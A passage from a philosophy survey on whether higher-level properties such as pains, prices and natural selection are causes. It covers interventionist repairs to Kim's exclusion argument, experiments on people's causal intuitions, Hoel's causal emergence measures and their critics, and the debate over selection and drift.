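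Under Shapiro and Sober's rule, higher-level properties can still be causes. But the card's redness makes no difference to a pigeon that pecks at anything square, so it doesn't cause the pecking, however carefully the controls are chosen.

### Baumgartner's objection and the repair

Michael Baumgartner pointed out in 2009 that Woodward's original definitions, taken literally, do require us to hold the base fixed. Weslake sets out his reasoning, which for the case of pain runs as follows:

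1. Pain causes a wince only if there is a possible intervention on the pain with respect to the wince.
2. Such an intervention must not affect the wince by a route that bypasses the pain, and it must be independent of every cause on such a route.
3. The neural process causes the wince by a route that does not pass through the pain.
4. Nobody can change the pain without changing the neural process.
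5. So there are no interventions on pain with respect to the wince, and pain does not cause the wince.

This argument is in one way worse for the nonreductive physicalist than Kim's, because it doesn't depend on causal closure or a ban on overdetermination. It applies whenever one property guarantees another and both seem to cause the same effect. The nonreductive physicalist can't avoid it by leaving the neural process out of the model, because step 2 covers every cause of the wince, including those the model omits.

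Woodward replied in 2015 that this was never the intention behind his theory. His repair uses a condition he calls independent fixability. A set of variables meets it if we could set each variable to any of its possible values, whatever the values of the others. The inert pill and the glass of water meet it, because a person could take both, either one alone, or neither. "More than 70 millimetres" and "exactly 85 millimetres" do not, because nobody could make the first false and the second true. When variables fail the condition because one supervenes on the other, an intervention on the higher-level variable can also change the lower-level one without invalidating the experiment.

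Weslake reaches a similar result by changing the definition of an intervention. On his definition, a cause can confound an experiment only if it can appear in the same model as the variable we are testing, and variables can appear in the same model only if we can set them independently. We can't set pain independently of a neural process that guarantees it, so the two can't appear in the same model. The process is therefore not a confounder, and step 5 no longer follows. Weslake also has a reason for the change that is independent of pain. Interventionists already think that two things can be cause and effect only if they could in principle be varied separately, so it is reasonable to require the same of confounders.

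He adds that the repair, like Bennett's reply to Kim, does not help dualists. They think that pain and the neural process could in principle be separated, so the two can share a model and the process is a confounder. Rellihan (2024), in *Functionalism, interventionism, and higher-order causation*, reads Woodward's condition as also meant to exclude combinations that the laws of nature forbid, which would give at least some dualists the same protection as physicalists. Weslake's reading suits physicalists who want to keep an argument against dualism, but Rellihan's fits the experimental spirit of the theory better, since no experimenter could separate a pain from its neural base under either physicalism or dualism.

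Woodward agrees with List and Menzies that higher-level properties can be causes, but disagrees with them about downward exclusion. For Woodward, a variable is a cause if some changes to it would change the effect. Changing a card from scarlet to cyan stops the first pigeon from pecking, so the card's exact shade is a cause as well as its redness.

He therefore needs another way to say what is special about redness, and he uses a condition he calls conditional irrelevance. A higher-level property meets this condition if, once we have fixed the property, changing its physical details would not affect the outcome. The condition closely resembles the screening-off condition for the kettle. Redness meets it for the first pigeon, and the temperature of a gas in a closed container meets it for the pressure.

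Total cholesterol does not make the difference to heart disease. Suppose, for simplicity, that the total is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Adding 20 units of either would raise a patient's total from 180 to 200, but adding LDL would raise the risk and adding HDL would lower it, so the total alone does not determine the effect. Whether prices or pains are more like temperature or total cholesterol is a factual question, and the answer may differ from one effect to another.

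### Can the repair exempt too much?

Hoffmann-Kolss argues that the repair is harder to state than it looks. Suppose an experimenter need not control for anything in the physical base of the factor under test, X. The natural definition of a base of X is a set of variables that together fix X's value. But such a set still fixes X's value if we add any other variable to it. Every variable would then belong to some base of X, and experimenters would not have to control for anything.

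She considers limiting the exemption to variables that are indispensable to the base. This fails too, as an artificial variable shows. Let "match" be 1 if the person takes both the inert pill and the water or neither, and 0 otherwise. We can't tell from the match alone whether the person took the pill, but we can if we also know whether they drank the water. So the water is an indispensable member of a set that fixes whether the person took the pill, and this rule allows the experimenter to ignore it, which would make the inert pill seem to cure headaches.

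Hoffmann-Kolss constructs cases that escape a ban on variables built by logic from others already in the model, so the ban is not enough. Let X = A + B and Y = C + D, where A, B, C and D are unrelated quantities, and let two new variables be A + C and B + D. The sum of the new variables minus Y equals X. The new variables therefore fix X together with Y but not without it, even though X and Y are unrelated. She concludes that a workable theory needs a substantial metaphysical claim about which variables are natural, or about which facts hold because of which others.

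Weslake's version handles the water correctly. The experimenter must control for the water because we could vary it separately from the pill, whether or not it belongs to some set that fixes the pill. Artificial variables still cause another problem, though. Suppose a model contains the pill, the match and the headache but leaves out the water. If we keep the match at 1 and give the pill, we have to give the water as well, and the headache fades. To reject this model, we need a reason to prefer "water" to "match" as a variable, which supports Hoffmann-Kolss's conclusion. The same difficulty arises in physics and chemistry, so it does not count against higher-level causes in particular.

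### Properties defined by their effects

Rellihan's objection targets functional properties. If we define pain by its causes and effects, the firing of certain nerve fibres amounts to pain only in a nervous system whose wiring gives the firing those causes and effects. Philosophers call the firing the core realizer of the pain, and the firing together with the wiring its total realizer.

Rellihan argues that functional properties fail both of Woodward's conditions. The firing is distinct enough from a wince to cause it. But pain, on this definition, consists partly in the fact that the firing leads to things like winces, so we can't vary pain and its characteristic effects independently. Ned Block raised a similar worry in 1989 but thought functionalists could escape it by adopting a counterfactual theory of causation. Rellihan replies that counterfactual theories need something like independent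 fixability, so the problem returns.

A functionalist can answer that the definition mentions only typical effects. Someone in pain can suppress a wince or be unable to move, so pain without a wince is possible. This answer is convincing for a single wince but less so for the whole set of effects, because a state that tended to produce none of them would not be pain. The objection also does not apply to effects outside the definition. If money is whatever people accept in payment, saying that people accept silver because it is money explains very little, but the fact that silver is money can still explain why thieves take it.

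Conditional irrelevance is harder for the functionalist to meet. Suppose an injury leaves the link from the fibres to the hand intact but cuts their links to the speech areas of the brain and to enough other regions that the firing no longer plays the whole role of pain. On the functionalist's definition, this person is not in pain, yet the hand pulls back when the fibres fire and stays still when they do not. So the firing still affects the outcome even when we hold the absence of pain fixed. Bennett's reply to Kim would rule out such cases, since she argued that a core realizer needs its usual surroundings to have its usual effect. Rellihan replies that in networks like the brain, cutting one connection rarely disables distant ones. He thinks temperature and redness meet both conditions, so on his view the problem is peculiar to functional properties. Woodward requires conditional irrelevance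 only for making a distinctive contribution, not for being a cause. A functionalist could therefore accept the result and still say that pain is one cause of the movement among others.

Weslake finds a related weakness in his own defence. It works when the physical cause of a behaviour guarantees the mental property, but most nonreductive physicalists think that many mental properties depend on more than that cause. For instance, someone's belief may be about water partly because there is water in their surroundings. Changing the surroundings while holding the brain fixed can change what the belief is about without changing the behaviour. To change the belief while holding the surroundings fixed, we have to change the brain, and the behaviour may then change. Interventionists can still count the belief as a cause, because they need only one suitable model in which it makes a difference.

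However, the same reasoning applies to a pocket calculator. What its internal states mean depends on the circuits and on how people interpret them. If we hold the interpretation fixed, changing which number a state stands for requires changing the circuits, which changes the display. By the same standard, the state's meaning causes the display. Weslake, who takes the example from Michael Rescorla, regards this conclusion as plainly wrong because the circuits would give the same display under any interpretation.

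But the pattern is not always misleading. Weslake counts air as a cause of a match's flame, although only the oxygen in the air matters to whether the match lights. He concludes that interventionism is consistent with mental causation, but that its defenders have yet to explain why minds are more like air than like calculators.

Economics has cases of both kinds. Whether a metal disc is money depends on the disc and on the law. If the government withdraws a coin, leaving the disc itself unchanged, a vending machine will still accept it because the machine responds only to size, weight and metal, but a shopkeeper who has heard the news will refuse it. Varying the surroundings while holding the local physical facts fixed is a more demanding test than Weslake's definition requires, and the coin's status as money passes it in the shopkeeper's case.

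### Do people share Kim's intuition?

Kim said his problem arises from "a perfectly intuitive and ordinary understanding of the causal relation". Blanchard and colleagues tested this claim in three online experiments with participants in the United States. They used imaginary plants and rocks instead of minds, because many people may not think of minds as physical.

In the first experiment, 68 participants read about plants called yorgis or rocks called kehlins. Lizards that eat a yorgi develop small tears in their arteries, a harmless condition called arteritis. One group learned that all yorgis are made of heavy alpha-molecules, which stretch the artery walls until they crack. The other group learned that some yorgis are instead made of sharp beta-molecules, which cut the walls. Both groups then read about a lizard that ate a yorgi made of alpha-molecules. They had to choose whether the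 plant caused arteritis because it was a yorgi or because it was made of alpha-molecules.

If people shared Kim's view, the second group should have favoured the molecules, since being a yorgi was multiply realizable only for that group. Instead, participants who had read about one kind of molecule mostly chose the molecules, while those who had read about two kinds were about evenly divided. The result was similar among the 52 participants who agreed that yorgis or kehlins are nothing more than assemblages of their molecules or particles.

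A forced choice can't show whether people think that one answer rules out the other. The second experiment, with 322 participants, therefore let them say that both answers were true. It also varied the wording, asking what "made the difference to", "caused" or "physically produced" the effect. Among the 214 who accepted the "nothing more than" statement, "both" was the most popular answer under every wording. With two realizers and the wording about production, where Kim's view should get the most support, 77 per cent chose "both" and 13 per cent chose only the molecules or particles. Downward exclusion got little more support. Participants chose only the higher-level kind more often when it had two realizers than when it had one, but even then at most 23 per cent did so under any wording.

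The third experiment had 218 participants and tested Kim's claim that a cause can bring about a higher-level effect only by bringing about its physical base. The version with two kinds of yorgi now also had two kinds of arteritis. Alpha-yorgis stretched the artery walls, and beta-yorgis made tiny holes in them. A lizard ate a beta-yorgi and developed holes. Of the 149 participants who accepted the "nothing more than" statement, most of those who read this version again said that both the kind of plant and its molecules caused the arteritis. But when asked what caused the holes, 64 to 71 per cent, depending on the wording, chose only the molecules. In the version with one kind of yorgi and one kind of arteritis, 10 to 19 per cent did so.

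Proportionality explains the answers about the holes at least as well as exclusion does. Being a yorgi was not enough to produce holes, since an alpha-yorgi would have stretched the walls instead. Many participants seem to have thought that being a yorgi caused the arteritis without causing the holes that constituted it, a combination that Kim's step rules out. Participants did not follow List and Menzies consistently either, since most also accepted the molecules as a cause of the arteritis, although the other kind of molecule would have caused it too.

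These results bear on Kim's claim that the exclusion principle is close to true by definition. If the principle were part of the ordinary meaning of "cause", we'd expect fewer competent speakers to contradict it. Kim could answer that the questions were about why the plant caused arteritis, and that people may accept two explanations without accepting two causes. Blanchard and colleagues think the wording is fair, since philosophers also ask which of an event's properties is responsible for its effect. But a follower of Jackson and Pettit could choose "both" and still believe that only the molecules produce the effect. The results also can't show whether pains or prices are causes, because the exclusion principle may be true even if most people reject it.

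The materials were also simpler than the cases most special sciences study. Each higher-level kind had only two realizers, and participants read exactly how each one worked. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people might be less willing to name a lower-level cause when there are many realizers or when nobody can easily describe the mechanism, as when a rise in interest rates lowers inflation.

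## Can the contribution of the higher level be measured?

Difference-making gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether a property contributes to an effect. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed a numerical measure instead. They measured how strongly a system's present state controls its next state, first in full detail and then in coarser descriptions, and found that a coarser description sometimes scores higher. They called this causal emergence, and concluded that a higher level can have more causal power than the lower level that determines it.

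Their measure, effective information, works like a randomised trial. An experimenter sets the system to each of its possible states equally often and records the state that follows. Effective information is how much one can learn, on average, about the state the experimenter set from the state that followed, measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

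*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) illustrates this with a system of four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to one of those three at random, each with a probability of one third. Once in state 4, it stays there. If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also follows a quarter of the time, so someone who doesn't know the setting has 2 bits of uncertainty about the result. Learning that the setting was state 4 removes all of it, but learning that the setting was 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely results, or log₂3 = 1.58 bits. The average uncertainty left is ¾ × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so learning the setting reduces uncertainty about the result by an average of 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits. Learning the result reduces uncertainty about the setting by the same amount, so the effective information is 0.81 bits.

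States 1, 2 and 3 can be merged into a single state A, with state 4 renamed B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the result always shows which one was set, so the effective information is 1 bit, which is higher than under the finer description.

Hoel explains the gain by comparing the system to a noisy telephone line. Someone who uses all four states as symbols can send 2 bits per step, but the receiver will often confuse states 1, 2 and 3. Using only A and B reduces this to 1 bit per step, which the receiver always reads correctly. Hoel therefore regards higher levels as error-correcting codes.

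The gain can occur without noise. Hoel describes a network of six logic gates, each of which is on only if both its inputs were on a moment earlier. The network is deterministic, but many of its 64 states lead to the same next state, so one often can't tell from the next state which state the network was set to. The effective information is 2.43 bits for the gates and 3 bits for the best coarser description. Simon DeDeo, an information theorist not involved in the work, told Quanta Magazine in *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) that desires and beliefs are not shorthand for the real causes, and that a finer description "would actually miss those causes".

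### A gain that depends on the settings

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the gain is only a matter of normalization, because the two levels undergo different experiments. Setting A and B equally often puts the system in state 4 half the time, but the fine-grained experiment puts it there only a quarter of the time.

Suppose we set states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The uncertainty about the result is then 1.79 bits, and knowing which state was set reduces it to ½ × 1.58 = 0.79 bits, so the fine-grained description now also yields 1 bit. If we instead keep the four states equally likely, A occurs three quarters of the time and B one quarter, and both descriptions yield 0.81 bits. In this system, the two levels always yield the same amount when they share a distribution. In general, the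 finer level can't yield less than the coarser one in such a comparison, because the exact state determines its group.

Aaronson is happy to say that he scratched his nose because it itched. He denies only that such causes pose any difficulty for reductionists.

In *A primer on causal emergence*, Hoel replies that each level needs its own experiment. Suppose a lamp comes on 80 per cent of the time when its switch is up and never when it is down. Trying the two positions equally often gives a connection strength of 0.61 bits. But if "up" covers three times as many arrangements of atoms as "down", Aaronson's rule requires us to try "up" three quarters of the time, which gives 0.43 bits. Hoel finds it absurd that the strength of the connection between a switch and a lamp should depend on a count of atomic arrangements.

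He is right that an electrician can ignore the atoms, but it doesn't follow that a description of the atoms would capture less. Hoel himself relates effective information to channel capacity, the most information that any choice of settings can send through a system. He accepts that no coarser model can exceed the capacity of the fine-grained system. In the four-state system that capacity is 1 bit, so merging the states only brings effective information up to the original system's limit.

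Hoel also suggests that nature, rather than an experimenter, might supply the settings. But if some natural source put the system in A half of the time and B the other half, the system would also be in state 4 half of the time. The fine-grained description would then yield 1 bit, however the source divided the remaining half among states 1, 2 and 3.

Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, raise a different problem. Hoel defines an intervention on a merged state as an average of interventions on the states inside it, and he allows mergers of states that behave differently. An intervention on the merged state is then ambiguous, much as "raise total cholesterol" is ambiguous between raising LDL and raising HDL. They also show that the order in which one leaves out a variable and merges states can change the result. They trace both problems to the averaging and to a uniform distribution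 that comes from outside the system. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives the usual defence of that distribution, that it is the most reasonable choice for someone with no prior information. This is a good rule for such a person, but a measure of causal power is supposed to describe the system, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel later acknowledged in *Now published* that the original mathematics had flaws. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) no longer relies on effective information and starts instead from two "causal primitives", sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability of the effect given the cause. Necessity is 1 minus the probability of the effect given that the system is in some state other than the cause.

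Hoel generalises these to whole systems. For a system with n states:

- determinism = 1 − (average uncertainty about the next state, given the present one) / log₂n
- specificity = (uncertainty about the next state when the present one is unknown) / log₂n
- score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism corresponds to sufficiency and specificity to necessity. Specificity is low when many states lead to the same few results. The score is 1 only if every state has a single successor and no two states share one.

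To divide the credit among levels, Hoel follows a path from the finest description to a coarser one, merging states step by step, and credits each step with the amount by which it raises the score. Here is the four-state system, with the states of each description set equally often:

| Description | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
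| 1 and 2 merged, 3, 4 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The total gain over the finest description, 0.59, is the system's degree of causal emergence. Hoel calls a system "top-heavy" if most of the gain comes near the end of the path, and complex if the gain is spread over many levels.

Hoel's new theory treats exclusion differently. In the 2013 theory, only the level with the most effective information counted, so a macro level could exclude the micro level beneath it. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, the journal version of the new theory, Hoel (2026) considers this result counterintuitive and abandons it. The micro level now keeps its contribution, and higher levels add to it.

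The new score also detects emergence in cases that the old one missed. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its own group. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after we merge each group into a single state, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

Hoel still recommends setting the states of each level equally often, but says emergence no longer depends on it. He can cite Comolatti and Hoel's earlier *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which found gains under several measures and several distributions. The one exception was overall effective information under the observed distribution, where Aaronson had said there would be no gain. The published version, *Consilience in Causation*, covers more than a dozen measures and finds that effective information is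 the most conservative.

In the four-state system, the gain survives Aaronson's rule. The score is 0.41 with the four states equally likely, and 0.81 with A at three quarters and B at one quarter. But the score, determinism plus specificity minus 1, is the mutual information between setting and result divided by log₂n. Both levels carry 0.81 bits, so the finer score is lower only because we divide by log₂4 = 2 instead of log₂2 = 1.

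Sufficiency and necessity involve no such division, but the score calculated from them still rises from 0.33 for the four states to 1 for the two groups, even under Aaronson's rule. This gain arises instead because a vaguer effect is easier to guarantee. State 1 gives each exact result a probability of only one third, but it is certain to be followed by some state in A. Similarly, a forecaster who predicts only whether it will rain is right more often than one who uses the same data to predict how many millimetres will fall.

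### When the gain disappears

Suppose we change the system so that state 1 always leads to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, while state 4 still leads to itself. Each state now has its own successor, so the fine-grained score is already 1. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 leaves it at 1, so the gain is zero. Someone who could observe only A and B would see no difference between this system and the original, since A still always leads to A. The gain therefore measures how much more orderly the system looks at the higher level than at the level below, not how dependable the higher-level law is.

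Merging states can raise the score even in a deterministic system. In Aaronson's example, the first seven of eight states all lead to state 1, and the eighth leads to itself. Merging the first seven raises the score from 0.18 to 1. But if a system is deterministic and no two of its states share a successor, the finest description already scores 1, so no merger can raise the score. The laws of classical mechanics meet both conditions for a complete, isolated system, because its exact state fixes both its future and its past. If the fundamental laws also meet them, no higher-level description can score above a complete physical one.

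Hoel answers that nobody knows whether the final laws of physics will be like that. He adds that only a closed model of the entire universe could be free of uncertainty, and that such a model contains no causes, since nothing outside it could intervene. This argument is close to Russell's view that fundamental physics has no causes, and it is a fair defence of using the theory for brains and cells. But it means that the amount of emergence depends on what a model leaves out. A reductionist can reply that if the gain disappears once the model includes everything, the higher level never added anything to what the physical world does.

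In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extend the theory by considering every way of merging states, not just one path. They credit each description with its gain over the best finer description that can be merged into it. A system with eight states has 4,140 possible descriptions, most of which contribute nothing. In the four-state system, merging 1 with 2, 1 with 3, or 2 with 3 earns 0.17 each, which helps bring the total for all descriptions to 1.35, although the highest possible score is 1. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the contributions generally don't sum to 1. The contributions are therefore not shares of a fixed amount of causation.

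Jansma and Hoel also drop an earlier requirement that a coarser description reproduce the dynamics of the finer one, because they found it made little difference to their results. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes a similar requirement central, counting a higher score as emergence only if the same coarse-graining turns the lower-level mechanism into the higher-level one. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 passes this test because the system is certain to stay in the group from any of the three. Merging states 3 and 4 fails because the chance of leaving that group depends on which of the two states the system is in.

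### Has Hoel answered Kim?

Hoel presents the theory as a response to the exclusion argument, but the four-state system satisfies Kim's premises. State 1 is sufficient for the system to be in A at the next step, so the higher-level effect has a sufficient lower-level cause. States 2 and 3 would have had the same effect, so state 1 was not necessary, which is why being in A gets a higher score. Yablo's pigeon example relies on the same reasoning. Anyone who thinks that causes are difference-makers already had a reason to prefer the higher-level cause, but the theory gives Kim no new reason to prefer it, because he thought that causes produce their effects.

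Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, reached a similar conclusion about the first version. Any intervention on a higher level is also an intervention on the lower level that fixes it, so we can't credit the result to the higher level alone. He thinks effective information measures how useful a description is for prediction and control, and he connects it with Dennett's account of real patterns. He argues that we shouldn't infer greater causal power, because "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". The objection also applies to the second version. Hoel writes that higher levels contribute additional causal power, but he also accepts that the lower level fixes everything about them. He has measured a real advantage of some descriptions over others, which scientists can use to choose a scale.

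### Replacement without loss

Zhang (2026), in *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences*, asks what a lower-level account would have to do to make a higher-level explanation redundant. He starts from Kim's warning about counterfactuals. If Socrates had not died, his wife Xanthippe would not have become a widow, but no causal process runs from his death to her widowhood. His death made her a widow simply because they were married. So an outcome can depend on a higher-level condition without that condition producing the outcome or explaining anything the lower level does not.

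Many explanations in the special sciences concern distributions, such as the spread of wages or the rate of errors, and not single events. Zhang says that an outcome depends distributionally on a higher-level condition if changing the condition would change the distribution of outcomes. To matter for explanation, the change must show up in a feature that the question is about, and persist across the relevant background conditions. If T is the feature and μ(x, c) is the distribution of outcomes under condition x and background c, then for some pair of conditions x₁ and x₂:

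T(μ(x₁, c)) ≠ T(μ(x₂, c)) for every relevant c

A lower-level account makes the higher-level explanation redundant only if it can replace that explanation without loss. It must preserve the same contrast between conditions, feature of the distribution, range of backgrounds and grain, meaning the distinctions that matter to the question. Scientists must also specify the account independently of the distribution it is supposed to explain, since otherwise they could build the answer into it.

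Zhang frames this in terms of what he calls stochastic supervenience, in which a lower-level state fixes only the probabilities of higher-level states. This is weaker than ordinary supervenience, because two identical lower-level states could differ at the higher level. Many physicalists would deny that this is possible for pains or prices. They can still use his test, since he treats ordinary supervenience as the limiting case in which one higher-level state has a probability of 1.

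His first case is the effect of minimum wages and trade unions on pay. Suppose five workers earn 6, 8, 10, 14 and 20 dollars an hour, and a new law sets a minimum of 9. If nobody loses a job and no other wage changes, the two lowest wages rise to 9. The median stays at 10, but the gap between it and the lowest wage shrinks from 4 dollars to 1. An economist who studies inequality among low earners will find an effect that the median alone doesn't show. The economist also needs to know what the same labour market would be like under another law. Comparing places with high and low minimum wages isn't enough, because they may differ in other ways.

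A complete record of every worker's skills, employer and negotiations might explain each of the five wages and reproduce the observed distribution. Zhang counts this as a reconstruction rather than a replacement if we can't use it to work out how the gap would change under a different minimum wage. A model of how firms and workers respond to wage laws could predict that change, and he doesn't rule out such a model replacing the original explanation.

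The second case is cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited mental resources. Psychologists might ask people to make quick choices while remembering either a short or a long list of numbers, and record their speed and accuracy. Zhang imagines that a heavier load increases the number of slow errors for both easy and hard stimuli, and compares two hypothetical neural models of this result.

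In the first model, a neural signal either gets through, giving a fast and correct response, or fails, giving a slow guess that is right half of the time. With easy stimuli, the signal gets through with a probability of 0.8 under low load and 0.6 under high load. With hard stimuli, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The chance of a slow error is half the chance of failure, so it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 for easy stimuli and from 0.2 to 0.3 for hard ones. In the second model, errors happen during fast responses, and slow responses leave time to correct them. The two models give these probabilities for easy stimuli:

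| Response | First model, low load | First model, high load | Second model, low load | Second model, high load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and correct | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Fast error | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Slow and correct | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Slow error | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Both models predict that the error rate rises from 0.1 under low load to 0.2 under high load, while the share of fast responses falls from 0.8 to 0.6. But the second model predicts no slow errors, so it can't explain why they increase. It could replace an explanation of the overall error rate, but not of the slow errors. The first model replaces the psychological explanation without loss, provided that scientists have independent evidence for its probabilities and for the rule linking signals to responses.

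Actual research has not reached this point. Zhang cites a 2026 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which people decided when to cross a road under different loads. In the best-fitting model, load made people less responsive to what they saw, and the researchers compared the model's predictions with electrical recordings from the brain. Zhang thinks this comparison makes the link between behaviour and brain activity explicit but does not show that a replacement would lose nothing.

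Zhang's test is more even-handed than most defences of the special sciences, because a lower-level explanation can pass it. But such a success would settle little. The first neural model works because it leaves out every difference between brains that doesn't affect the probability of transmission. That probability is itself multiply realizable, so the model replaces a psychological explanation with one from neuroscience, another special science. Replacing the psychological explanation with one from physics would require deriving the same pattern from particles, across the same range of people and tasks. Loewer's Mentaculus is supposed to make this possible in principle. If it does, Zhang's test gives no reason to think that the psychological explanation is irreplaceable.

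Kim could accept all of this. Zhang says that higher-level conditions need no productive powers beyond those of their bases, and he proposes to recast Kim's challenge as a question about what a lower-level explanation preserves. A follower of Kim can therefore agree that cognitive load explains the slow errors and still insist that only failed neural signals, or the particles that realize those signals, produce the errors.

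## Is natural selection a cause or a summary of births and deaths?

Population geneticists usually list four causes of evolution: natural selection, mutation, migration and drift. Drift is change by chance, as when a flood drowns more brown snails than yellow ones although colour has nothing to do with which snails drown. Bourrat (2018), in *Natural Selection and Drift as Individual-Level Causes of Evolution*, notes that geneticists use the word "forces" for these four more often than "causes". The philosopher Elliott Sober defended this usage in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), where he compared evolutionary theory with Newtonian mechanics.

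In mechanics, a body keeps its velocity until a force acts on it. The Hardy–Weinberg law is the counterpart in genetics. Suppose 60 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population are version A and the rest are version B. If the animals mate at random and nothing else interferes, 36 per cent of the young inherit A from both parents and 48 per cent inherit one copy of each version. A's share in the new generation is 36 per cent plus half of 48 per cent, which is 60 per cent again. So a change in the share needs an explanation, much as a change in velocity does.

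Evolutionary forces can also balance each other. Suppose one bacterium in 100,000 mutates in each generation into a harmful form that leaves 1 per cent fewer descendants. Mutation makes the harmful form more common and selection makes it rarer, and the two effects cancel out when one bacterium in 1,000 has that form. Drift is less like a force, because a force has a direction. We can predict how far drift is likely to move version A's share, but not whether the share will rise or fall.

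### One generation of insects

In a hypothetical population, 100 insects of type A and 100 of type B reproduce without mating and then die. Each B leaves 2 offspring on average and each A leaves 2.2, or 10 per cent more. The next generation has 220 of type A and 200 of type B, so A's share rises from 50 per cent to 220/420, or 52.4 per cent. In general, if p is A's share and a and b are the average numbers of offspring, the new share is pa/(pa + (1 − p)b). If the averages stay the same, A reaches 72 per cent after ten generations.

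Every number in the sum is a count of insects or births, and no term stands for a pressure. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930, which relates the speed of selection to how much fitness varies, does not supply one either, because its result follows by algebra once we have fixed how many offspring each type leaves. In this example each type differs from the overall average of 2.1 offspring by 0.1, so the variance is 0.01. The theorem gives an increase in the average of 0.01/2.1, or 0.0048, which matches the actual rise from 2.1 to 2.1048.

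### A trend in many lives

Mohan Matthen and André Ariew drew a conclusion from facts like these in "Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection" (2002), as did Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and Ariew in "The Trials of Life" (2002). On their view, the causes of evolution are separate events in individual lives, such as one insect escaping a spider and another failing to find food. Selection is a trend in those events and not a further cause acting on the insects, just as a city's death rate summarizes deaths but doesn't cause them. Philosophers call this the statistical view and its defenders statisticalists.

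Matthen and Ariew's two ways of thinking correspond to two meanings of "fitness". In the everyday, causal sense, a fast gazelle is fitter than a slow one because speed helps it escape. In population genetics, the fitness of a type is its expected rate of increase. Only this statistical fitness appears in the formula, and Matthen and Ariew doubted that any general method exists for calculating it from a list of an animal's advantages.

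Statisticalists count as selection the change we would predict from the expected rates, and as drift any departure from it. Suppose the two types of insect do equally well on average, and each of the 420 offspring is equally likely to be of either type. Type A will still have 220 or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. The same births can therefore be selection in one population and drift in another, so selection is not simply a summary of actual births and deaths.

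Roberta Millstein, who regards selection as a causal process in populations, distinguishes selection from drift by what happens to the organisms. If thrushes catch more yellow snails because yellow shells are easier to see, that is selection, because colour affects which snails die. The flood is drift because colour did not affect which snails died. An advantage of this distinction is that someone watching the thrushes could identify selection before counting survivors.

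Walsh and colleagues also argue, as Bourrat reports, that explanations by selection are relative to a model, whereas causes are supposed to be the same however we describe them. An example shows why this is plausible. The insects live in two fields, and in each field type A leaves 10 per cent more offspring than type B.

| Field | A parents | A offspring | B parents | B offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
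| Wet | 20 | 66 | 80 | 240 |
| Dry | 80 | 88 | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 100 | 154 | 100 | 260 |

A's share rises in both the wet field and the dry field, but falls from 50 to 37 per cent overall. Whether A is the fitter type seems to depend on whether we count the fields as one population or two.

A biologist would still ask what caused these totals. Most of the A insects live in the dry field, where every insect does badly. Swapping insects between the fields would show that being type A helps in both places and that the dryness causes the overall decline. The totals were misleading about causes, and the biologist could discover this only by asking a causal question. Jun Otsuka and colleagues also replied in 2011 that causal relations in general depend on context, so dependence on context cannot disqualify selection as a cause.

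### Twenty founders or four thousand

Reisman and Forber (2004), in *Manipulation and the Causes of Evolution*, appealed to experiments and relied on Woodward's test, by which a variable is a cause if changing it in a controlled way changes the effect. Their main example is an experiment that the geneticists Theodosius Dobzhansky and Olga Pavlovsky published in 1957.

Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky crossed fruit flies from Texas and California that carried different variants of the third chromosome, known as PP and AR. They started ten populations with 20 flies each and ten with 4,000 each. In all twenty, half of the third chromosomes were PP at the start. The small populations soon grew, and every population then fluctuated between roughly 1,000 and 4,000 adults, so the two groups differed only in their number of founders. After about a year and a half, PP made up about 20 to 35 per cent of the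 third chromosomes in the populations with 4,000 founders, and about 16 to 47 per cent in those with 20.

PP became rarer in every population, which suggests selection against it at high frequencies, but the size of the decline was less predictable in populations with few founders. The experimenters had set the starting share of PP, so chance cannot have affected that, but it did affect which other genes the flies carried. Dobzhansky and Pavlovsky reasoned that the success of a PP chromosome depends on the genes that accompany it, and that 20 flies carry a small and uneven sample of the genes of two regions. Selection therefore acted on a different mix of genes in each small population.

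Reisman and Forber conclude that drift is a cause, because the experimenters manipulated it by changing the number of founders and the outcomes changed. An experimenter can manipulate selection too, for example by adding an antibiotic to a dish of bacteria. Shapiro and Sober (2007) reach the same conclusion by arguing that a test of a higher-level cause should not hold its physical base fixed. In the drift experiment, holding the base fixed would mean keeping every individual fly, which is impossible when reducing the founders from 4,000 to 20.

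### How statisticalists can answer

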